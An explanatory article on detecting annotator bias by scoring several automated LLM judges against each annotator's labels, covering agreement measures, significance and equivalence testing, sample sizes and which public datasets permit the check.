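# Detecting annotator bias by comparing automated judges' accuracy across annotators

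## Annotators, automated judges and what annotator bias means

Annotator bias is a systematic departure of one person's labels from what the labelling rules call for. It matters wherever people treat human labels as correct, as they do in many AI benchmarks. One way to look for it is with automated judges, which are programs, usually language models, that give the same kind of label as the human annotators. Researchers ordinarily compare a judge's labels with human labels to evaluate the judge, but they can also use the comparison to learn about the annotators. To do this, they split the human labels by annotator and measure the accuracy of several judges on each annotator's labels. If all the judges are less accurate on one person's labels, those labels deserve a closer look. The check has no settled name or founding paper, and it appears mostly as a per-annotator table in the appendix of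 a benchmark paper.

### Items, rules and the reference column

A labelled benchmark starts with items that need labels. An item may be a model's answer to a question, a pair of answers to compare, or a record of the steps an AI agent took on a task. The builders then write labelling rules, which list the possible labels and when each one applies, and people called annotators use these rules to label the items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, points out that there is no answer key for checking the annotators' work, so the written rules define, or are supposed to define, the correct label for each item.

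Annotators make mistakes, so projects often collect several labels per item and merge them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie et al., 2023) describes the usual ways to merge labels. In manual adjudication, a person reviews the conflicting labels and decides. A majority vote takes the most common label, which assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and err at random. Probabilistic aggregation works without that assumption and estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that write research reports, two annotators independently labelled how far a report met a given criterion, and a third went back to the report to settle disagreements. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students marked each run of a phone-operating agent as a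 success or a failure, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one label.

Whatever the method, each item ends up with a single label, and these labels form the reference column, which many papers call gold labels or ground truth. The merged column doesn't record who gave which label, so it can't be used to compare annotators. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, ask dataset builders to release every annotator's labels. Their example is HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings of AI answers. Its first release included only the mean score of five annotators, and a later update added the individual ratings.

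Builders also decide who labels what. With divided items, each annotator labels different items, which gives the most labelled items for a given budget. With shared items, several annotators label the same ones. For *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, two people labelled the same 500 records of agent runs, and the researchers scored an automated judge separately against each person's labels. Researchers can also compare a judge's accuracy across annotator pools, which are groups of people recruited in the same way, such as experts or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online). *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses 1,600 machine-written summaries, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. An annotator subset is all the labels from one annotator or one pool, together with the items they belong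 to.

### What a judge's accuracy measures

An automated judge reads an item together with the rules and returns a label. It costs far less than a person, so researchers use judges to score AI systems at a scale human labelling could not reach. They first have to check whether they can trust the judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Several people rate each item in a validation set, and the researchers merge the ratings into one gold label per item. The judge then labels the same items, and the researchers treat high agreement with the gold labels as evidence that the judge is good. Judge credibility in this sense is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human label.

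Accuracy lumps two kinds of mistake together. Where the labels are pass and fail, sensitivity is the share of truly passing items that a rater passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing items that the rater fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the pair to work out how a judge's mistakes distort a benchmark score. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 500 are correct, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The judge passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so the system appears to score 60% when it should score 50%. The judge's own accuracy is (450 + 350) / 1,000, or 80%. In general,

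accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity,

where *p* is the share of items that truly pass. Had 900 of the 1,000 answers been correct, the same judge would have reached 88% without being any better at the job.

Many papers report Cohen's kappa beside accuracy, or in place of it. Two raters who label at random still agree some of the time, and kappa subtracts that chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the formula:

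kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. In the example with 500 correct answers, the judge passes 60% of all the answers and an annotator who follows the rules passes 50%. By chance alone they would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%, of the items. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa is hard to compare across sets of items because it falls steeply when one label dominates. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates this with two examiners who agree on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa is 0.18 if 52 of those agreements are "yes" and one is "no", but 0.77 if 27 are "yes" and 26 are "no".

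Errors in the human labels carry over into all of these measures. Sensitivity and specificity are defined in terms of items that truly pass or fail, but a researcher sees only the label that an annotator gave. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement does not arise, or that a fixed protocol has resolved it, and they treat the human verdict as true. Narayanan argues that agreement with humans is a property of both the judge and the particular people who supplied the labels, not of the judge alone, and that a merged gold score hides which people the judge agrees with.

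### Why annotators' labels differ

Two annotators can disagree for reasons that have little to do with one another. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research and from the statistics of psychological testing, and treat a label as a measurement with a true value and several sources of error. Behind the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* they place a hidden quantity,

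Y\*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ,

which fixes how likely the annotator is to give the correct label. Here μⱼ stands for the item's true label, βⱼ for how hard the item is for anybody, ρᵢ for the annotator's stable tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ for momentary noise. Where annotators may hold different views of what is right, Chew and colleagues put μⱼ + δᵢⱼ in place of μⱼ, with δᵢⱼ standing for annotator *i*'s own settled interpretation of item *j*. Difficulty belongs to the item. The remaining terms cover four ways in which annotators themselves differ.

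Random error is momentary noise, such as when a tired or distracted annotator misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. The same annotator might well label the item differently the next day.

Strictness is a general tendency to give low or failing labels, and leniency is its opposite. A strict annotator may understand the rules the same way as other annotators but require more for a pass. Chew and colleagues count strictness among annotators' stable tendencies, along with lack of expertise and lack of care, so an annotator who consistently differs from the others is not necessarily strict.

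Annotators may also interpret the rules differently. Suppose a rule requires an answer to cite evidence. One annotator takes this to mean evidence for every claim, and another takes it to mean evidence for the main claim. Each applies a consistent standard, and they disagree only on answers that cite evidence for the main claim but not for every claim. This can look the same as strictness in the totals, since the first annotator fails more answers, but the difference disappears on items to which the rule does not apply.

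Finally, annotators may have legitimately different opinions, for instance on whether a joke is offensive or a longer answer is more helpful. Plank defined human label variation as plausible variation in annotation in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), and preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold.

Chew and colleagues' model uses the same term, δᵢⱼ, for different readings of the rules and legitimate differences of opinion. Separating them requires knowing what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply one belief set out in the rules, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. Disagreement in a prescriptive task means that someone misapplied the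 rules or that the rules were inadequate. In a descriptive task, it may be an honest difference or a mistake, and there is no correct answer to show which. Labelling posts by personal taste is therefore bias when a moderator is supposed to apply company policy, but not when a survey asks respondents for their opinions.

Whether a departure counts as bias depends on whether the task has a correct answer. Random error is never bias, because it is not systematic, though enough of it will ruin a set of labels. A legitimate difference of opinion is not bias either. Strictness is bias if the rules set the line between pass and fail and the annotator draws it elsewhere. A different reading of the rules is bias if the rules settle the point. If they leave it open, the annotator has not broken them, and the rules need work. Röttger and colleagues regard some gaps as inevitable even in long guidelines.

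Many tasks fall in between. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct for an item, and they note that annotators usually still have to pick one. An annotator who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable and habitually picks "no" will produce labels that look strict, although arguably none of them is wrong.

It is also hard to tell error from opinion after the fact. Xu and colleagues attribute errors to invalid reasons such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, but annotators' reasons can't be read from their labels alone. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators therefore wrote an explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether their own and their colleagues' explanations made sense. A label may be an error if the annotator who chose it no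 longer accepts their own explanation.

The term "annotator bias" has other meanings. Artstein and Poesio use it for each annotator's own distribution of labels, e.g. one person choosing "statement" 30% of the time and another 40%, without implying that either is wrong. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) applies it to people who write a dataset's examples, whose habits of phrasing a model can learn instead of the task.

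### Three judges, two annotators, six accuracies

In an invented example, two annotators, A and B, each label 1,000 answers as pass or fail. In each set, 500 answers deserve a pass. A follows the rules, but B is strict and fails 100 of those 500. Three judges then label all the answers. The figures ignore chance variation.

| Judge | True sensitivity | True specificity | Accuracy against A | Accuracy against B |
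|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| Judge 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 82% |

The judges are no worse on B's answers than on A's, yet all three appear to lose between six and eight points. The arithmetic for Judge 1 is simple. It passes 90 of the 100 answers that B wrongly failed, and each of these now counts as the judge's mistake. It fails the other 10, and these now count in its favour. The net loss is 80 answers in 1,000. (This supposes that Judge 1 treats those 100 answers like any other good answers. If B had failed borderline cases that the judge also tends to fail, the loss would be smaller.)

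If B had followed the rules as A did, the two columns of accuracies would match, apart from chance differences, and the labels would look consistent. But consistent labels can still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers can share a prejudice. If A were as strict as B, the judges would score equally badly on both, and the comparison would not reveal the bias. If only Judge 1's accuracy dropped on B's labels, the first explanation to consider would be a problem with Judge 1, because all three judges are scored against the same labels and faulty labels would normally lower every judge's accuracy.

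A lenient annotator would also lower the judges' accuracies, so a drop alone doesn't show whether an annotator is strict or lenient. Sensitivity and specificity, computed with B's labels as the truth, help distinguish the two. B fails 600 answers and Judge 1 fails 360 of those, so Judge 1's apparent specificity falls from 70% to 60% while its apparent sensitivity stays at 90%. A lenient annotator would lower the apparent sensitivity instead. Pass rates are another clue. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that operate phones, tabulates the judge's agreement with each annotator and compares each annotator's pass rate with the judge's to look for strictness or leniency.

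A shared drop in the judges' accuracy is a reason to examine B's labels, but it doesn't prove that B is biased, since B may have been assigned harder answers or the judges may share a mistake. Artstein similarly advises that an annotator who disagrees with colleagues more than they disagree with each other is not necessarily worse, but that someone should find out why the annotator differs.

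## How to run the check, from annotator records to a table of accuracies

In the invented example, A's and B's labels were already separate. In a real project, someone has to keep each annotator's labels separate, choose which annotators to compare, and run the judges so that only the annotator differs between columns of the table.

### Preparing the records and the judges

The check needs a table with one row for each label a person gave. Each row holds an item identifier, a code for the annotator, the annotator's pool, the label, and features of the item that may affect its difficulty, such as its topic, its length and the AI system that produced it. The labels have to be the ones annotators gave on their own, before they discussed disagreements or a third person adjudicated, because discussion removes the differences the check is meant to detect. Narayanan warns that in SummEval, the set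 of 1,600 summaries described earlier, the "id" field identifies the source article, which 16 summaries share. Using it as the item identifier silently merges the 1,600 items into 100.

The next step is to choose whether to split by individual annotator or by pool, before looking at any accuracies. Splitting by individual makes sense when a few people labelled many items each. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators rate only 10 pairs of answers each, and found tests on single annotators "severely underpowered". With so few labels per person, only pools are worth comparing.

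Choosing which annotators to compare after seeing the accuracies is risky because chance can produce large gaps. Suppose six annotators label 30 items each and a judge is truly 90% accurate against every one of them. The best and worst of the six observed accuracies will still differ by about 14 points on average. A researcher who tests the widest gap in the table will therefore often find an apparent difference that is due to chance. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared expert and crowdworker labels and wrote the decision rules into a dated plan before each run, including the result that would end the analysis. A plan for this check should name the split, the judges, the main measure and the smallest gap that would matter in practice.

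The judges also have to stay the same throughout. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and caution that their results describe one five-week window, because companies update hosted models, sometimes silently. If a researcher ran A's items in March and B's in June, a model update could look like a difference between A and B. It is safer to run all the items together, with one model version, one prompt and one set of settings, and to store every verdict.

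Small choices in the set-up can matter more than the annotators do. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers in a comparison, three judges reversed their preference on between 24% and 45% of items. When only the output format changed, from a structured record to a bare answer, one judge gave the same verdict on just 47% of 500 items. Researchers who use pairs of answers should therefore run both orders and decide in advance how to count a reversal. Rerunning the judge in the same order would not reveal a position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model in the study by Norman and colleagues, gave nearly identical verdicts from run to run but chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

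### Filling the table

Each judge is then scored against each annotator's own labels, not against the majority label for the item. Majority labels would mix other people's decisions into a column meant to describe one annotator. The choice of reference can also change the result a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a judge whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority of experts.

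Every cell of the table should hold four numbers: how many items it rests on, the judge's accuracy, Cohen's kappa, and the judge's positive rate minus the annotator's. For the invented example, where a positive label is a pass and each cell rests on 1,000 items, the table looks like this:

| Judge | Against A: accuracy, kappa, rate difference | Against B: accuracy, kappa, rate difference |
|---|---|---|
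| Judge 1 | 80%, 0.60, +10 points | 72%, 0.46, +20 points |
| Judge 2 | 85%, 0.70, −5 points | 79%, 0.57, +5 points |
| Judge 3 | 90%, 0.80, 0 points | 82%, 0.64, +10 points |

The rate difference shows whether a judge is more lenient or stricter than an annotator, which accuracy and kappa do not. Any single value depends on both the judge's leniency and the annotator's, so Judge 2 looks strict compared with A and lenient compared with B. The change from A's column to B's is more informative. The difference rises by 10 points for all three judges because A passes 50% of answers and B passes 40%, while each judge passes the same share of both sets. If the judges' own pass rates had differed between the sets, a difference in the items would be the first explanation to consider.

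Accuracy alone is misleading because, as shown earlier, it shifts with the mix of labels. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which are violations. One judge catches 76% of the violations (its sensitivity) and clears 85% of the harmless responses (its specificity). The other catches only 57% but clears 92%, and its accuracy is higher, at 90% against 85%, because most responses are harmless. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is higher for the judge that catches more violations (81% against 75%). Sensitivity and specificity are worth adding to the table wherever an annotator gave enough labels of each kind, but they don't fully solve the problem, because an annotator's errors distort them too.

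Kappa alone also misleads, because it falls steeply when one label dominates. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts checked annotations that were overwhelmingly correct. They agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067, which on its own would suggest that they labelled almost at random.

The two measures also have to cover the same items. Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.5 for the best judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their raw figure leaves out the items that people called ties. With three possible labels and the one-third chance agreement they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, so chance correction can't explain the whole gap.

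### Testing whether a gap is larger than chance

The right test depends on whether the annotators labelled different items or the same ones.

When the items are divided between annotators, a permutation test is simple and makes few assumptions. If a judge is equally accurate against A and B, swapping the annotators' names between items should make no systematic difference to the gap in accuracy. The researcher shuffles the names among the items, keeps each label and verdict in place, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. Fisher's exact test does the same kind of comparison for one judge by counting all possible shuffles. If a judge matches A on 27 of 30 items and B on 24 of 30, the accuracies are 90% and 80%, but the p-value is 0.47.

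The permutation test extends easily to several judges. The researcher averages the gap over the judges and shuffles the names as before, keeping all the verdicts on an item together. They need to stay together because the judges often fail on the same items, so three judges on 30 items do not provide 90 independent observations.

When annotators have labeled the same items, a paired bootstrap makes better use of the data. The researcher draws items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping every annotator's label and every judge's verdict for each item drawn. The researcher then recalculates the gap in accuracy for each of a few thousand such samples, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Related items should be drawn as a group. Narayanan resampled SummEval by whole articles rather than single summaries because summaries of the same article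 resemble each other.

Pairing helps because only the items on which A and B disagree affect the gap in the judge's accuracy. Suppose both label the same 200 items pass or fail and differ on 30, and the judge matches A's label on 22 of those and B's on 8. The gap is 14 items in 200, or 7 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. If the judge's accuracies were 87% and 80% on two separate sets of 200 items, the interval for the same 7-point gap would just include zero.

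A regression can handle several judges, annotators and item features at once. Let *q* be the probability that judge *k* agrees with annotator *i*'s label on item *j*. Then

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *c* + *J*ₖ + *A*ᵢ + *I*ₖᵢ + θ·*x*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of agreement, *c* is a constant, and *J*ₖ reflects judge *k*'s overall accuracy. *A*ᵢ is the shift that all the judges share for annotator *i*, so a strongly negative value corresponds to the pattern for B in the invented example. The interaction, *I*ₖᵢ, is an extra shift specific to judge *k* with annotator *i*. If it is large while *A*ᵢ is near zero, that judge is probably the problem. The item's measured features, *x*ⱼ, have weights θ, and *u*ⱼ represents whatever else makes the item hard. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% is a shift of −0.81 in log-odds.

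When several annotators label the same items, all their labels help to estimate *u*ⱼ. If the items are instead divided up so that each has only one annotator, the regression can tell a difficult set of items from an unusual annotator only as far as the measured features capture difficulty.

In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose regressions of this kind for evaluating automated judges. They model the grade itself rather than agreement, so they can estimate each grader's strictness directly. They fit the models with Bayesian methods, which give a range of plausible values for every effect, and warn that the usual intervals based on the normal distribution often understate uncertainty when data are scarce.

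Whatever the test, a large table invites false alarms. Four judges and six annotators make 24 cells. If no annotator differs from the rest and the researcher tests every cell at the 5% level, about one will come out significant anyway. Averaging over the judges first leaves six tests, one per annotator. The Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% threshold by six, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, and it remains valid when the tests depend on one another. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *r*-th with

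0.05 × *r* / (*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)).

The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

### How many items each annotator needs

The number of items per annotator decides what the check can find. For two annotators with separate sets of equal size, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ when each set contains about

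*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To tell 90% from 80%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 items per annotator. A Bonferroni correction for six comparisons raises that to about 303. Comparing one annotator with five others pooled needs fewer, about 140 each before any correction, because the pooled accuracy is less noisy.

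Many published tables have too few items per annotator to detect anything but large gaps in accuracy. With 30 items each, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is about 29 points, such as 90% against 61%. With 100 items each it is about 15 points, and with 500 about 6. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, six annotators labelled 30 responses each, and a table gives the judge's agreement and kappa with each annotator. The table has the right form for the check, but with so few items it could reliably identify only a very unusual annotator. Pooling the results gives 180 comparisons, but this doesn't help identify one annotator, and the comparisons cover only 90 distinct items because two people labelled each.

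These figures also suppose independent items. Ten questions about the same text give less information than one question about each of ten texts.

### Why a non-significant gap does not show consistency

In the example with 30 items each, the judge's accuracy was 90% for A and 80% for B, with a p-value of 0.47. An approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from 8 points in B's favour to 28 points in A's. The data are compatible with two equally reliable annotators or with one very poor one, so they don't show that A and B label consistently.

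To claim consistency, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which assumes the gap is large unless there is evidence that it is small. The researcher first sets a margin, say 5 points, below which a gap would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the gap is below +5 and above −5. Equivalently, the researcher can check whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. If a judge is truly 90% accurate against both annotators, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5 points requires about 617 items per annotator. A margin of 10 points requires about 154.

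Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward they can always pick a margin that gives the result they want. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that treats effects within 0.18 in log-odds as negligible. At 90% accuracy, an effect of 0.18 is a drop of about 2 percentage points, which few annotation projects could verify.

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, instead set the margin to a fraction of the difference in agreement between two groups of human annotators on the same items. They then replaced one human at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement changed by less than the margin. On a set of political statements rated for truthfulness, average agreement went from 0.098 to 0.100 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows many raters and missing labels). The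 equivalence test still failed, with a p-value of 0.155, because the estimates were too variable.

Their idea for the margin is useful, but their test statistic is not a good one to copy, because it treats the number of bootstrap samples as the number of observations. On their other dataset, of film ratings, the p-values tended to fall as they drew more bootstrap samples, even though they had collected no new data. Reading equivalence directly from the bootstrap interval avoids this problem.

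### Comparing the judges with other annotators

A judge's 80% accuracy against one annotator is hard to interpret without knowing how often other annotators agree with that annotator. Where annotators labeled the same items, the table should therefore include an extra row that scores colleagues as if they were judges. It is fairest to score one colleague at a time and average the results, because a majority vote is less noisy than any single rater's labels.

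In *EUDAIMONIA*, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.9% of items (kappa 0.76) and the judge agreed with annotators on 86.7% (kappa 0.71), so the judge matched a person nearly as well as another person did. Judges can also agree with people more than other people do. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of web pages for training language models, six people classified documents in two groups of three, and each had a higher average kappa with two language models than with the other people. In such a case, a low human row suggests that the annotators themselves differ, and a single odd column is weaker evidence of bias.

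A more formal comparison is the alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 shared items. It works as follows for pass-or-fail labels:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the excluded annotator.
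2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the excluded annotator's. This proportion is the judge's advantage probability. Do the same count for the annotator. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's proportion exceeds the annotator's proportion minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
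4. Repeat for every annotator and correct the p-values by the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

In *LEXAM*, a benchmark of law exam questions, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the test to three legal experts who had each graded the same 50 answers. They set ε to zero and excluded each expert in turn, comparing how far that expert's grade and the judge's grade were from the average of the other two experts' grades on each answer. The judge, a combination of three language models, came closer than the excluded expert on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. All three results remained significant after correction.

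The test was designed to decide whether judges can replace annotators, but its results for each annotator are also useful for this check. If the judges had a much larger advantage over one annotator than over the others, that annotator would be disagreeing unusually often with colleagues as well as with the judges. *LEXAM* reports advantage probabilities of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.74 for its three experts, so none of them stands out.

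The advantage probability has the same weakness as accuracy when one label dominates. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, human raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral, a model that also gave mostly top scores, had an advantage probability of 0.87 on factual consistency, while the other models had about 0.45.

The original test does not apply when different people labelled different items. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets failed the requirements of the earlier tests. Their replacement draws several human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's, and checks that agreement does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough. The replacement doesn't use the annotators' identities, so it can't single out one annotator. Its group variant can test pools of annotators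 separately if each item has at least three labels from the pool being tested.

Omar and colleagues test for non-inferiority, meaning that the judge may be better than a person but must not be much worse. This test suits a decision about replacing people. A claim that two annotators are consistent should be tested for equivalence instead, because a gap in either direction counts against it.

### Which datasets permit the check

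Many public datasets can't be used for the check because their builders discarded the information it needs. Narayanan audited 13 resources used to validate judges. The eight criteria included two identifiable annotator pools, shared items, separate labels for each pool, at least 300 items and at least three raters per pool on every item. Only SummEval met the requirements for comparing pools item by item. WMT, a collection of machine translation ratings, allowed comparisons only between whole translation systems.

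The audit understates how many datasets could support the check, because several of its criteria are needed only for Narayanan's comparison of two pools. In the smaller version of DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, all 123 raters rated every item. DICES failed only because one system wrote all the responses, which rules out comparing systems but not comparing annotators. HANNA, a set of rated stories, failed because it lacks separate pools, although it has 22 individual raters. ChaosNLI is unusable for any version of the check because it gives only the number of people who chose each label.

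Jha also tried PRISM and HelpSteer2, but neither worked. PRISM is a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and each conversation belongs to one participant. No two people rate the same item, so their ratings can't be paired, and any comparison between participants would also compare their conversations. HelpSteer2 came without stable annotator identities, so nobody can group its individual ratings by person. According to Narayanan, it also includes only the three ratings that agree most out of up to five, so the labels most likely to reveal an unusual annotator are missing.

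The ten datasets assembled by Calderon and colleagues, who required annotator identifiers and several labels per item, are more promising. Five have categorical labels, and in three of those the average annotator gave more than 196 labels: 403 for a set of restaurant reviews, 640 for ratings of emotional support, and 1,914 for climate articles. But annotators in all three answered several questions about the same text, so the number of independent items is smaller than these counts.

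## What a difference between annotators' subsets can and cannot prove

With enough items, a researcher can be sure that a judge agrees less often with annotator B than with annotator A, but the difference alone doesn't show why. The researcher can use probability theory to calculate the agreement rate expected under each possible cause, whether that is a biased annotator, a different set of items or a flaw in the judge. These expected rates ignore chance variation.

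### How an annotator's errors change a judge's score

Suppose each item either passes or fails, and let *p* be the share that truly pass. The judge has sensitivity *s*ⱼ and specificity *c*ⱼ, and the annotator has *s*ₐ and *c*ₐ. Suppose also that the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's, given an item's true label.

On an item that truly passes, the two raters agree if both pass it or if both wrongly fail it. The probabilities are *s*ⱼ*s*ₐ and (1 − *s*ⱼ)(1 − *s*ₐ). The same reasoning applies to items that truly fail, with specificity in place of sensitivity. Weighting the two kinds of item by how common they are gives

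agreement = *p* × [*s*ⱼ*s*ₐ + (1 − *s*ⱼ)(1 − *s*ₐ)] + (1 − *p*) × [*c*ⱼ*c*ₐ + (1 − *c*ⱼ)(1 − *c*ₐ)].

The main number in each cell of the table is the judge's accuracy against the annotator. An item that both the judge and the annotator get wrong counts as a success.

The formula becomes much simpler if each rater is equally accurate on passing and failing items. Call the judge's true accuracy *q*ⱼ and the annotator's *q*ₐ. Then *p* drops out, and

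agreement = *q*ⱼ*q*ₐ + (1 − *q*ⱼ)(1 − *q*ₐ) = 1/2 + 2(*q*ⱼ − 1/2)(*q*ₐ − 1/2).

A coin toss would score 1/2, so *q*ⱼ − 1/2 is the judge's margin over chance. The annotator's errors multiply that margin by 2*q*ₐ − 1, which is 0.9 for an annotator who is 95% accurate and 0.5 for one who is 75% accurate.

| Judge's true accuracy | Score against a 95% accurate annotator | Score against a 75% accurate annotator | Drop |
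|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Random annotator error lowers every judge's accuracy but leaves the judges in the same order, and the best judge loses the most. Each judge should keep the same fraction of its margin over chance, here five-ninths. If the strongest judge's accuracy barely changed while the weakest judge's fell by 15 points, random error by annotator B would be a poor explanation.

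*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the same formula to convert scores against a language model's labels into estimated scores against human labels. The model's labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 3,212 answers, so a classifier that scores 90% against the model should score about 88% against people. The conversion assumes that the classifier is just as likely to match the model's label when the model and people disagree as when they agree. That assumption is questionable because a third of the 80 disagreements involved ambiguous answers, which may also be difficult for a classifier.

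An annotator's errors can reverse the ranking of two judges. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that label errors always preserve the ranking of any two classifiers only if the errors are equally likely on every item and from any class to any other. Real annotators make more mistakes on hard items. Suppose an annotator is perfect on the easy half of a set and 60% accurate on the hard half. One judge is 80% accurate on the easy items and 100% on the hard ones, which is 90% overall. Another is 100% accurate on the easy items and 70% on the hard ones, which is 85% overall. Measured against this annotator's labels, the better judge scores 70% and the worse judge scores 77%.

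### How leniency and strictness change the scores

Rearranging the general formula shows how much each of the judge's strengths counts:

agreement = constant + *p*(2*s*ₐ − 1) × *s*ⱼ + (1 − *p*)(2*c*ₐ − 1) × *c*ⱼ.

The constant, *p*(1 − *s*ₐ) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*ₐ), is the same for every judge. For example, a lenient annotator who passes every good answer and 40% of the bad ones has a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.6. If half the answers are good, the weight on the judge's sensitivity is 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the weight on its specificity is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An extra point of sensitivity therefore raises the judge's measured accuracy against this annotator five times as much as an extra point of specificity.

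Two judges with opposite leanings illustrate the effect. The strict annotator in the last column has the lenient annotator's error rates, but swapped.

| Judge (sensitivity, specificity) | True accuracy | Score against the lenient annotator | Score against the strict annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (0.95, 0.65) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Strict (0.65, 0.95) | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The two judges are equally accurate, but each scores 12 points higher than the other when measured against the annotator who shares its leaning toward strictness or leniency. This effect can rank a less accurate judge above a more accurate one. For example, a strict judge with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.97 has a true accuracy of 85%, but would score only 66% against the lenient annotator.

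Averaging over the judges hides all this. The average is 0.68 in both columns, the same score each judge would get against an annotator who made random errors on 20% of items. The average reflects how many errors an annotator makes, while the difference between the lenient and strict judges' scores reflects the direction of those errors. A panel should therefore include judges of differing strictness, and the researcher should look at each row of the table as well as the average.

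Balanced accuracy, which Collot and colleagues recommend, solves part of the problem. With the lenient annotator's labels as the truth, both judges have a balanced accuracy of 0.71, so the measure correctly ranks them as equal. The reason is easiest to see with Youden's index, *d* = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which contains the same information because balanced accuracy is (*d* + 1)/2. An annotator's errors multiply every judge's *d* by the same factor:

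(share of the annotator's passes that are right) + (share of the annotator's fails that are right) − 1.

A common positive factor can't change the order of the classifiers. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes balanced error as the only measure built from the two error rates that preserves this order for every level of label noise and every mix of classes. The classifier with the lowest balanced error on the faulty labels therefore also has the lowest on the true ones. But this only helps to compare judges within one annotator's subset.

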